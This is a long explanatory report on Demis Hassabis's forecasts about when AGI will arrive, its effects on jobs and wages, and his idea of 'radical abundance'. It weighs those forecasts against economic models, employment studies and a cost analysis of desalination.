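# Demis Hassabis on AGI, jobs and a post-scarcity economy, 2023–2026

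## Who Demis Hassabis is, what he means by AGI, and what he said before 2025

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and entrepreneur who co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and led it until August 2026. From the start, DeepMind aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Since late 2022 he has also made claims about its economic effects. He expects AGI to change work and thinks it could end scarcity, a prospect he calls "radical abundance". He argues that a society without scarcity will need a new economic system. He has no training as an economist and often appeals to economists to take up these questions, but people listen to his views on them because of what he has built.

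### Career and commercial position

At 12, Hassabis was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. He designed video games in the 1990s and then took a doctorate in neuroscience because he wanted to know how the brain produces intelligence before he tried to build it, TIME reported in a January 2023 profile. When he looked for investors in 2010, the business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The investors were "quite confused", he recalled in a May 2026 talk at Stanford (McDowell, 2026).

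DeepMind started with games because a game has a score, and a program can learn from the score alone by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Its first system saw only the pixels of the Atari game Pong and could not win a point for months. In March 2016 a much later system, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players of the board game Go, four games to one.

AlphaFold, which DeepMind began straight after that match, made his scientific reputation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Fifty years of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 structures. AlphaFold predicted about 200 million, nearly every known protein, and DeepMind gave them away. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that three million researchers in 190 countries now use them. He shared the 2024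 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. He calls protein folding a "root-node problem", one whose solution makes it possible to solve many others, and he later applied the same idea to energy in his case for abundance.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations. In their messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way to free Hassabis for the big picture, and Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". Fortune's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the next flagship Gemini model was months late and that OpenAI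 and Anthropic had each hired away senior researchers, among them John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5 percent on the news.

Every statement in this record comes from a leader of a company that stands to profit from AGI. The staff message that called this "a pivotal moment in human history" also said that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here". Hassabis has said that rivals water down the definition of AGI and speak with too much certainty, partly to raise money. A reader may fairly suspect him of similar motives, though his statements do not all favor his company's interest. He has tended to give later dates than his rivals, and at Stanford he said the public was right to be concerned. He also picks words for effect. In May 2026 he said that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", by which he means the new era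 that AGI would open. He said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* that such terms were "a little bit provocative" and that he wanted governments and economists to hurry.

### What he means by AGI

Hassabis gave his fullest short statement of the definition in April 2025. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview for TIME, Perrigo (2025) reminded him that Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI within Donald Trump's presidency and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it could come as early as 2026. Hassabis answered that it depended on the definition, and that DeepMind's had always been "having all the cognitive capabilities humans have". His test is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. The system would also have to propose a mathematical conjecture worth solving, not just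 solve one. He thought existing AI could not generate such hypotheses.

Perrigo suggested that this was a scientist's definition, and that technologists define AGI as a system that can do economically valuable labour better or cheaper than a human. Hassabis liked the contrast.

The Einstein test would be hard to run fairly because any current model has been trained on text about relativity. A fair trial would need a model trained only on what physicists knew before Einstein finished the theory in 1915. Hardly any human would pass the test, so it measures ability against the best that human minds have done and is a poor guide to what an ordinary job demands.

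Hassabis's definition of AGI leaves out cost, so his date for AGI is not a forecast of when jobs will be lost. If AGI meant a machine that does paid work more cheaply than people, a date for AGI would largely be such a forecast. Under his definition, a system could fail the test for years while it drafts contracts, writes software and answers customers, and employers could cut staff long before he would agree that AGI had arrived. Job losses could also come later than AGI, because a system with every human cognitive ability might at first cost more to run than a clerk's salary, and it would still need a capable robot body to fix a boiler. The dates Hassabis and Amodei have given for AGI, 2030 and 2026, may also refer to different machines. Hassabis himself has one set of expectations about work for the years before AGI and another for the years after.

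### His dates for AGI

In May 2023 Hassabis said human-level AI could be "just a few years" away, according to Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*. In February 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him for a year in *Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis didn't name one, but he said the founders had thought of DeepMind in 2010 as a 20-year project and he believed it was on track. He said he would not be surprised to see "AGI-like systems within the next decade".

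In April 2025 he told both Perrigo and 60 Minutes (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*) that AGI was five to 10 years away. In June 2025 he told Wired (2025) that the chance of AGI within that span was about 50 percent. By May 2026 his estimate at Stanford was 2030, plus or minus a year, and he told Axios that 2029 had become possible. In an essay published in July 2026, he predicted that AGI would arrive in "a few short years".

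Hassabis's statements about when AGI will arrive are mostly consistent with one date, 2030. Twenty years from 2010 is 2030, five to 10 years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035, and his May 2026 answer is 2029 to 2031. "A few short years" from mid-2026 also fits 2030. His looser phrases are a bad guide because he used nearly the same words in 2023 and 2026, which on their own would suggest that AGI had slipped by three years.

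His confidence did change, however. In April 2025 he still allowed for 2035, and a 50 percent chance of AGI within the range left considerable room for it to come later or not at all. A year later he had dropped the later half of the range. He told Axios he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path, citing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, as the visible sign. The revision matters for economic policy because a government that plans for 2035 has about twice as long to prepare as one that plans for 2030.

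### A forecast that came true

In the April 2025 interview, he told Perrigo he was "pretty sure" that AI systems would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a prediction specific enough to check. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the interview.

Less than 17 months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem by proving that the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents found the proof in 88 hours and that another model took 17 more to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution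 of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's model Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean that independent mathematicians verified the next day.

Hassabis was therefore right about the hardest kind of problem, although both proofs came from Google's competitors. The proofs do not show that AI passes his test for AGI, because people had posed both problems long before. People had also developed much of the approach to Navier-Stokes. Quanta traces the central strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had learned to build a breakdown out of an infinite cascade of well-behaved solutions. The AI completed the step that they could not. Hassabis had distinguished solving problems from posing them in the same answer as his forecast,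 when he asked whether a system could produce conjectures as interesting as the Millennium problems themselves. The proofs do strengthen the point about jobs, since machines now do some of the most demanding intellectual work even though AGI, by his definition, has not arrived.

### Work and the economy in his statements of 2022 to 2024

Before 2025 Hassabis talked a lot about science and little about jobs. He made his first economic claim of this period in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when he told TIME that in a world of radical abundance there should be "less room for that inequality". He added that the wealth from AGI should reach as many people as possible, and he liked the ideas of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every citizen, and universal basic services, under which the state pays for essentials such as housing and transport.

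TIME observed that he did not explain how such a system would work. Its profile also quoted Paris Marx, who hosts a podcast critical of the technology industry. Marx replied that DeepMind's owner has to maximise value for its shareholders and has no interest in redistribution. In Marx's view, society lacks the political will, and a new technology will not create it. Marx's objection concerns whether abundance would lead to equality, not whether abundance is possible. Hassabis had already partly conceded the point, since a basic income would be less necessary if abundance reduced inequality by itself.

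Hassabis next reached a large audience on 60 Minutes in April 2023. In CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), the remarks about jobs came from his colleagues. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said AI would disrupt the jobs of "knowledge workers", including writers, accountants, architects and software engineers. James Manyika, a senior vice president, said that some occupations would decline and others grow, but that the biggest change would be within existing jobs, more than two-thirds of which would be redefined. Hassabis was asked more broadly whether change would outstrip people's ability to adapt. He didn't think it would, because humans are an "infinitely adaptable species" and had taken to smartphones without effort. He did not mention in the broadcast that people might lose their occupations, which is a much larger adjustment than learning to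 use a phone.

Manyika's answer includes two forces that economists weigh against each other, labour displacement and the new-task effect. Labour displacement happens when machines take over tasks that employers used to pay people to do. The new-task effect is the creation of new kinds of work for people, which in the past offset displacement. Economists also use the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital and land. If an economy produces 100 and pays its workers 60, and machines then double output to 200 while total wages stay at 60, workers as a group lose no income. But the labour share falls from 60 percent to 30 percent, and the owners' income rises from 40 to 140. Abundance and inequality can therefore grow together, a possibility that the November 2022 remark does not address.

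The long interviews of 2023 and 2024 added little on any of this. Ezra Klein's conversation with him in July 2023, *A.I. Could Solve Some of Humanity's Hardest Problems. It Already Has*, focused on clean energy and drug discovery. That month, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder did cover the low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya and India who classify data to train AI, and whether their jobs would last.

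Patel came closest to the main issue in February 2024, when he asked why a system like Gemini had not automated large parts of the economy, as would have seemed certain five years earlier. Hassabis treated this as an engineering question. He said chatbots could summarise and write boilerplate, which was "only a small part of what we all do every day", but still needed planning, memory and better reliability. His answer implies that more work becomes exposed to automation as those gaps close, but he did not say so and talked instead about better assistants for scientists and doctors.

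The hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork asked Hassabis more directly in the same month. The topics listed for the episode, *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* (2024), include how society should prepare for AGI and which job is the most AI-proof. The hosts and Hassabis spent less than three minutes on the job question and more than seven on whether AI would concentrate power.

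## Will AGI take people's jobs?

In April 2025, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had a plan for the political disruption that would follow if AI hit the labour market. Hassabis offered no plan and said economists needed to do more serious work on it. He expected that, before AGI, people would manage sets of AI agents that did the mundane work. A writer, for example, would pick the idea and write the final article, while agents did the background research. He thought some people would face disruption, but on balance he expected better and more fulfilling jobs, because he believed earlier technologies had turned out that way. He did not extend that precedent to AGI itself. With AGI, he said, the questions would be how to share the gains and where people would find meaning.

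### His statements since then

In June 2025, Hassabis repeated the first half of this answer, telling Wired that new technologies generally lead to new jobs that "are actually better" and that AI tools would make people "a little bit superhuman". He also said that people would not want machines to do everything, and gave the example of a nurse, whose empathy is part of the care. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes all three remarks.

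By January 2026 Hassabis expected some job losses soon. At Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, told him that studies had found no discernible effect of AI on employment and attributed the rise in US unemployment to over-hiring after the pandemic. According to the World Economic Forum's machine-generated transcript, he replied that AI would probably begin to affect entry-level jobs and internships in 2026. He thought he could already feel hiring slowing at his own company. He still expected new and more valuable jobs over the next five years or so, but after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory".

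Hassabis advised undergraduates to become extremely good with AI tools, which he thought might prepare them for a profession better than a traditional internship. That may be true of skills, but an internship also gives students an employer who might keep them on.

At Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis told students that they would be "super powered" for at least the next 10 years and that it was hard to predict beyond that. According to McDowell's transcript, he also guessed that people might work more in small entrepreneurial ventures than in big companies, then added "I don't know". The 10-year forecast fits awkwardly with his prediction, to the same audience, that AGI would arrive around 2030. He was promising students about six good years after AGI, a period he had called uncharted territory four months earlier. He may think that employers will take years to adopt AGI once it exists, but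 he didn't say so.

### The disagreement with Dario Amodei

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects much faster losses. By June 2025 he had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. At Davos he again gave a range of one to five years. Fortune (2026) reported that he had predicted the loss of half of all white-collar jobs, but in his session with Hassabis he applied that figure only to entry-level ones.

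Hassabis told Bloomberg on 20 January 2026 that his own forecast would be "a lot longer", according to Stellar Moments' summary of the interview, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). His reason was that AI is very good at some things and poor at others. An employer who wants to hand over a task and forget about it needs a system that can do all of it, not just 95 percent.

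Hassabis's point is a good reason to expect people to stay involved, but a weaker reason to expect most of them to keep their jobs. Suppose 20 employees do the same job and AI can reliably do 95 percent of it. One person could then do the remaining work of all 20, and the firm would need the other 19 only if customers wanted far more of what it sells. His point is stronger when nobody knows in advance which 5 percent AI will get wrong, because someone then has to check everything.

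The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes close to testing whether AI can do whole tasks. It measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time managed 2.5 percent, which supports what Hassabis said three months later. But in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, about 16 times as much. The model still fails on most projects, and a freelance project with a written brief is easier to hand over than a job in which colleagues keep changing what they want. Even so, the obstacle Hassabis gave as his reason for a much longer forecast is shrinking fast.

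Amodei suggested at Davos that he and Hassabis might differ only on timing. Amodei thinks AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, and Hassabis is less sure how soon that can happen without people. Amodei accepts that labour markets adapt, as they did when farm workers moved into factories and later into offices, but he worries that AI will improve too quickly for them to adapt again.

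Hassabis told the Stanford audience that AI would have 10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive 10 times faster, taking a decade instead of a century. Over a century, much of the adjustment happens as children enter different trades from their parents, but over a decade, a 45-year-old accountant has to change occupations mid-career. If he is right about the speed, earlier technologies are a less reliable guide to how AI will affect jobs.

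### Who would do the new jobs?

Hassabis's optimism about the years before AGI rests on four claims: AI will mostly take over mundane tasks, people with AI tools will produce more, new kinds of work will appear, and employers will hire people to do that work. The last is the weakest. In the past, employers had little choice but to hire people for new work. A power loom could only weave cloth, so when cheap cloth created work for designers and shop assistants, only people could do it.

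Steven Levy, who interviewed Hassabis for Wired, objected that AGI could do the new jobs too. The objection follows from Hassabis's own definition of AGI, since a system that met it could learn a new office job as well as a person could. Its owner could then copy it thousands of times, whereas each new employee would need training. Even Hassabis's example of a new job, managing a set of agents, is cognitive work.

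Suppose AI can do a task as well as a person who takes an hour, and charges $2 for it. An employer who pays someone $20 for that hour can save $18 by switching to AI, and competitors who switch can charge customers less. The person's wage for that task cannot stay above $2 unless buyers want a human to do it or AI capacity is limited.

A shortage of chips could protect wages for a while. If there are only enough chips for 1,000 hours of this work and customers want 5,000, people will do the other 4,000, and the owners of the chips can charge about as much as people do. The protection weakens as companies build more chips, but it lasts longer if the chips have more profitable uses. An owner who could earn $30 from the same computing in drug research won't rent it out for $2, so the most a person can be paid for the work rises to $30.

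Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches the general version of this result in a 2025 chapter on the long-run effects of AGI. As computing expands, wages converge to the value of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. Some work that is not essential for growth may stay exclusively human, but the labour share still falls towards zero. Pay can hold steady even as the labour share shrinks. Restrepo is writing about AGI in general, not responding to Hassabis.

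### The robot nurse

Hassabis's best reply to Levy is the example of nursing, because patients may want a human. If they won't accept a machine, it won't replace nurses even at $2 an hour. Nurses' pay then depends on how much patients, insurers or the state will spend on human care.

But patients want a human for only part of what nurses do. Few care who keeps the records or watches the monitors. If such tasks take up half of each shift, a hospital that automates them could provide the same amount of bedside care with 50 nurses instead of 100. It could also keep all 100 and double the time they spend with patients, which would give them the better job Hassabis has in mind. The choice would depend on the hospital's budget, not on patients' preference for human nurses.

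The effect on jobs also depends on how strongly people prefer a human, and that preference may change when the alternative is nearly free. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argues in *Intelligence saturation* that automation lowers wages sharply if people can easily swap in-person services for virtual ones, and that workers in physical jobs are protected if people value what they provide. He says researchers could and should measure this. Hassabis's remark about nurses is an intuition about one occupation, though it is probably correct for many patients.

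Nurses are also safe at present because robots cannot do the physical work. Hassabis does not expect that to last. He told Bloomberg that a breakthrough in robotics was 18 months to two years away, though he stressed how hard it is to match the human hand. In the long run, then, only people's preference for a human would protect nurses' jobs.

Care work could not easily take in everyone who loses an office job either. If millions of former office workers retrained as nurses, they would compete for the same posts and push down pay, unless spending on care rose just as quickly. The example therefore supports the claim that some jobs will survive because buyers are paying partly for a human, but not the broader claim that most displaced workers will move into better jobs.

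### Lower pay or fewer jobs

A pay ceiling of $2 an hour would not necessarily cause unemployment, because employers might hire plenty of people at that wage if people would accept it and the law allowed it. Whether AGI leads to low pay or lost jobs therefore depends partly on what people can live on if they refuse the work.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has studied this question with two economists at the company. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model an economy in which competing firms can hire people, run copies of an AI system, or do both. They address the question in general and are not replying to Hassabis. They stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

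The model separates competence from coordination. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding and writing, and it raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Coordination, the ability to work with others, determines how large a firm can grow before lost information and conflicting aims reduce output by more than another worker adds. In the numerical example, coordination is a score, *c*, and the most productive firm has 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers. A score of 0.75, the value assumed for most people, gives a best size of six workers, and a score of 0.95 gives 34. At a score of 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

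The paper sets a threshold for each of these two abilities. AI is "supercompetent" when it beats every human at every task, and "supercooperative" when its coordination score passes 1.

The example has 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators are poor at both but good at helping others work together. Firms need both skills and are limited by the weaker one, so competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, an average that low scores pull down sharply. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. A team of people can therefore outperform an AI system that is better than the average person.

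Imas and colleagues then add an AI system about as capable as the average person working alone. All 14 people keep their jobs, but the AI firms' extra output lowers prices, and wages fall with them. Wages for coders and writers drop from 4.15 to 2.90, and for coordinators from 2.41 to 1.30. If AI then becomes supercompetent without getting better at coordination, coordinators earn 0.48, while coders and writers still have work but earn 0.39, less than a tenth of their wage before AI.

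Coordinators do roughly the work that Hassabis expects of people who manage agents. They earn more than other humans while AI is highly skilled but bad at teamwork. When AI becomes supercooperative, a single giant AI firm takes over the largest market and some coordinators lose their jobs. If AI passes the thresholds for both skill and cooperation, both coordinators are out of work, while coders and writers still find jobs in a smaller market.

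These jobs are safer for now because AI agents still work together poorly. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs. Managing agents may be a good job for some years, but it depends on a weakness that AI companies are trying to fix.

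The result that wages fall before jobs disappear depends on people accepting very low pay. In the main example, anyone who stays out of production has an income of 0.25, so even very low wages are worth taking. Imas and colleagues also try a version where that income is 1 and AI gradually gets better at coordination. All 12 coders and writers keep working until the AI's score reaches about 0.85. At that point, firms that use only AI become cheaper than firms that use only people, and all 12 lose their jobs at once.

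Imas, who directs research on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, wrote when the work came out that AI would likely affect wages before employment. If so, a government that tracked only the unemployment rate could miss the early damage. But where minimum wages or other sources of income stop pay from falling far, job losses could come first.

### How fast economists expect it to happen

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, expects slower change. In July 2026 he estimated job displacement at about 10 percent within a decade.

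*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, works out what different rates of AI progress would mean for the US economy by 2030, without committing to any one of them. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper also includes a survey of US adults, whose median answers implied a 4 percent fall in cognitive employment.

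Even in the extreme scenario, the share of cognitive workers without a job is much smaller than the share of cognitive work that AI does. Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment is close to this scenario. Hassabis expects AGI by about 2030 but only ordinary disruption until then, which is possible if employers are slow to adopt AI. If they adopt it quickly, his date for AGI fits the extreme scenario better than his jobs forecast does.

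### The evidence on young workers

In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. This is close to what Hassabis forecast for junior jobs at Davos, and it makes sense if AI takes over mundane work, because employers give much of that work to beginners. Over-hiring after the pandemic could still explain part of the gap if it was worst in exposed fields such as software.

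The Banque de France found a similar pattern in October 2026. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Firms can adjust by leaving vacancies unfilled, without dismissing anyone. AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022 and could replace few employees at first.

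A Statistics Canada study is less favourable to Hassabis's forecast. It found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in November 2026. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was hurting young workers.

Together, the three studies moderately support what Hassabis says about junior jobs, at least in the United States and France. They provide much less evidence about his claim that better jobs will replace the lost ones. To test that claim, researchers would have to follow the young people firms did not hire and find out what work they do instead and how much it pays.

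## Radical abundance: could AGI end scarcity?

Hassabis's optimism about the period after AGI rests on "radical abundance", and he promises nothing about jobs in that period. He used the phrase on 60 Minutes in April 2025, but CBS News quoted only those two words and explained them as "the elimination of scarcity". That month he told Perrigo the term meant that people would no longer live, in any meaningful way, in a "zero-sum resource-constrained world". In June he described it to Wired as a kind of golden era in which AGI had cured terrible diseases, lengthened lives and found new sources of energy. In February 2026, in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*, he placed it 10 to 15 years away and said people would use the new energy to "travel the stars".

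Hassabis treats three claims as one: many goods will become very cheap, resources will stop limiting growth, and society will stop being zero-sum. Any one could be true without the others. For example, streaming has made recorded music almost free, but it hasn't removed the limits on growth or stopped people outbidding each other for flats.

### From fusion to asteroids

Hassabis starts with root-node problems. He asked Perrigo to imagine that AI had helped solve fusion (getting energy by joining light atomic nuclei), optimal batteries and superconductors (which carry current without loss). Energy should then cost "basically zero". Desalination plants could end water shortages, since they need only energy and seawater. The same energy could split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel, which would open up space. Asteroid mining would then remove the limit on materials.

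Hassabis also said that the infrastructure for mining asteroids would take decades to build. Two months later he told Wired that 2030 would begin an era in which people travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy. By May 2026, according to McDowell's transcript, he expected people to travel to the stars and use the solar system's resources within "10, 20, 30 years".

Hassabis's 2030 forecast is not credible as a date for star travel. At the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, reaching the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than 70,000 years. He may have meant only that the era would begin with AGI, which he also expects around 2030. His case for abundance doesn't depend on star travel, because asteroids in the solar system would supply the materials.

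The claim that energy would cost almost nothing is weaker. Sunlight is free, but someone still has to pay for the solar panels, the land and the grid connection. Fusion fuel might be cheap too, but the reactor would not be. Rockets have the same problem, because fuel is a small part of what a launch costs today and most of the money goes on the rocket and the people who build and fly it.

### What free electricity would do for water

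Most new desalination plants use reverse osmosis, in which pumps force seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. The International Energy Agency, in *Wired for water*, puts the electricity needed at about 2.5 to 6 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre (1,000 litres). In April 2025 the Saudi Water Authority got the separation step down to 1.7 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, according to Guinness World Records' *Lowest energy consumption for a reverse osmosis water separation step*.

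Some desalination plants now produce water for about $0.50 per cubic metre, and electricity accounts for 45 to 55 percent of that, according to *The Role of Reverse Osmosis as an Essential Desalination Technology*. Free electricity would therefore cut the figure to about $0.25. An older breakdown in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Sea Change* (2020) puts energy at only 35 percent, which would make it about $0.33. In that breakdown, capital costs account for another 35 percent, chemicals 12, maintenance 6, and filters and membranes 5. Most of the remainder is labour.

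Cutting the cost of desalination by a third to a half would be valuable, but the industry has already made a bigger cut since the 1990s, when desalinated water cost about $1.50 per cubic metre. Desalination still supplies less than 1 percent of the fresh water people withdraw, and the IEA counts more than 3 billion people in areas of high water stress, almost 1 billion more than two decades ago.

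For households, delivery is often a bigger obstacle than the price of water at the plant. Someone who uses 100 litres a day needs 36.5 cubic metres a year, which costs about $18 at today's best price and would cost $9 with free power. Many countries still lack the storage, pipes and treatment works to deliver that water.

Price matters more to farmers, who account for about 70 percent of water withdrawals. Irrigating one hectare with half a metre of water over a season takes 5,000 cubic metres, which would cost $2,500 now and $1,250 with free electricity. If the hectare yields six tonnes of wheat at $200 a tonne, the whole harvest sells for $1,200. A wheat farmer therefore couldn't afford the water even with free electricity, though a tomato grower might.

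As Hassabis could point out, free energy would also make it cheaper to pump water inland and to produce the steel and cement for the plant. But the price would approach zero only if building and maintaining the plant also cost next to nothing. For that, robots and AI would have to replace most of the engineers, builders and maintenance crews. Radical abundance therefore depends at least as much on automating labour as on fusion, and that automation would also take away many people's wages.

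### Land, status and power

Perrigo objected that people could still amass wealth by mining asteroids, and that "land is finite". Hassabis partly agreed, claiming only that the world would stop being zero-sum "at least from a resource perspective". He said people would probably still want power, which politics would have to deal with. He considers limited resources a major source of conflict and inequality, though not the only one.

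He made a bolder claim at Stanford, that humanity would be in a non-zero-sum world for the first time. In the usual sense of the term, it has been in one for a long time. Average US income has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Over 150 years, that growth makes the average person almost 20 times richer, and Americans could not have raised the average by taking from one another.

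Positional goods would stay scarce even with unlimited materials. If 1,000 families want the 100 houses with a sea view and everyone's income rises tenfold, 900 families still go without. The houses may also become more expensive relative to incomes, because families can bid with the money they no longer spend on food and power. Owners of the best land would then collect part of the gain from cheap goods. Cheap water could make deserts habitable, which would help people who need space, but it wouldn't add land in central London.

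Levy, of Wired, objected that rich countries already have enormous abundance and share it unfairly. He also argued that people know how to fix climate change and lack only the resolve. Hassabis agreed that people are bad at cooperating when it requires sacrifice. He again pointed to desalination, arguing that with free, clean energy, nobody would have to give up water for someone else to have it.

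That is a good argument about a river that two countries share, but desalination plants can themselves become targets. The IEA reports that after war broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, an attack on a plant on Iran's Qeshm island disrupted the water supply to 30 villages, and another strike damaged a plant in Bahrain.

### The slowest step in production

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones asks what would happen if machines could perform every task a human can. This premise is close to Hassabis's, though Jones doesn't address him by name. He thinks growth may well accelerate, but that "weak links", the steps that are hardest to speed up, will delay the large gains. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because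 someone still has to decide what to compute.

Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic, faces the same problem. He told Fortune that it takes 10 years on average to get from a disease target to a market-ready drug. Isomorphic wants to do almost all of the design on computers, but it will still have to test the drugs in people. If trials take six of those 10 years, patients would still wait six years even if design were instant.

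Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) turns this idea into a formula. The formula uses the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If *σ* is below 1 and machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy's costs, total output rises by a factor of [1/(1 − *s*)]^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

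Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. If *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. With *σ* at 0.3, the value they prefer, output rises by less than a fifth. But if *σ* is 0.75, output more than triples, and as *σ* approaches 1 the gain has no limit. Much of the argument about abundance therefore depends on *σ*, which economists can estimate only from an economy without AGI.

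The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of free energy. If energy makes up 8 percent of costs and *σ* is 0.5, output in the existing economy rises by about 9 percent, a one-off gain equal to a few years of normal growth. The calculation leaves out new industries that only free energy would make possible, and Hassabis expects much of the benefit to come from those.

In the model, long-run growth depends on whether any tasks still require people. If machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks but can never do the other 5 percent, output rises about 3.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (*σ*) is 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such work include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines eventually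 do everything, growth in the model becomes explosive.

The model allows for something like radical abundance, provided AGI comes with robots that can do all physical work. But there is a tension in Hassabis's optimism, because work that only humans can do, such as the nursing in his example, holds back growth in the model. The more of these jobs remain, the further the economy stays from unlimited abundance.

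Weak links limit growth less in some models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

At Stanford, Hassabis said he was "a little bit astounded" that economists were sceptical and were asking where AI was showing up in GDP, the value of everything an economy produces. His own formula is 10 times the Industrial Revolution at 10 times the speed, a hundredfold effect, and he said even that was probably too low.

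Hassabis didn't say what the formula measures. If it measures income, the US record of 2 percent annual growth gives an idea of the scale. At that rate, income rises about sevenfold in a century. The same rise in a decade would take growth of about 22 percent a year, and a rise 10 times as large would take about 53 percent.

Economists expect nothing close to that. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters for a central forecast and another that assumed rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the AI experts' answers separately. At the other extreme, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits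 to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, predicts much faster growth on the expectation that automation will come sooner.

The table compares these forecasts with Jones and Tonetti's preliminary simulations and the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues. Some figures are for total output and others for output per person, but this difference explains little of the gap between the lowest and highest figures.

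| Forecast or scenario | Annual growth | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Median economist, central forecast (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2.5% | 2050 |
| Median economist, rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 3.5% | 2050 |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress (Morningstar) | 5.3% | 2050 |
| Machines keep improving at past rates (Jones and Tonetti) | 2.5% | 2075 |
| All machines improve as fast as computers (Jones and Tonetti) | almost 10% | 2040 |
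| Extreme scenario (Korinek and colleagues) | 15% | 2030 |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% | 2040 |

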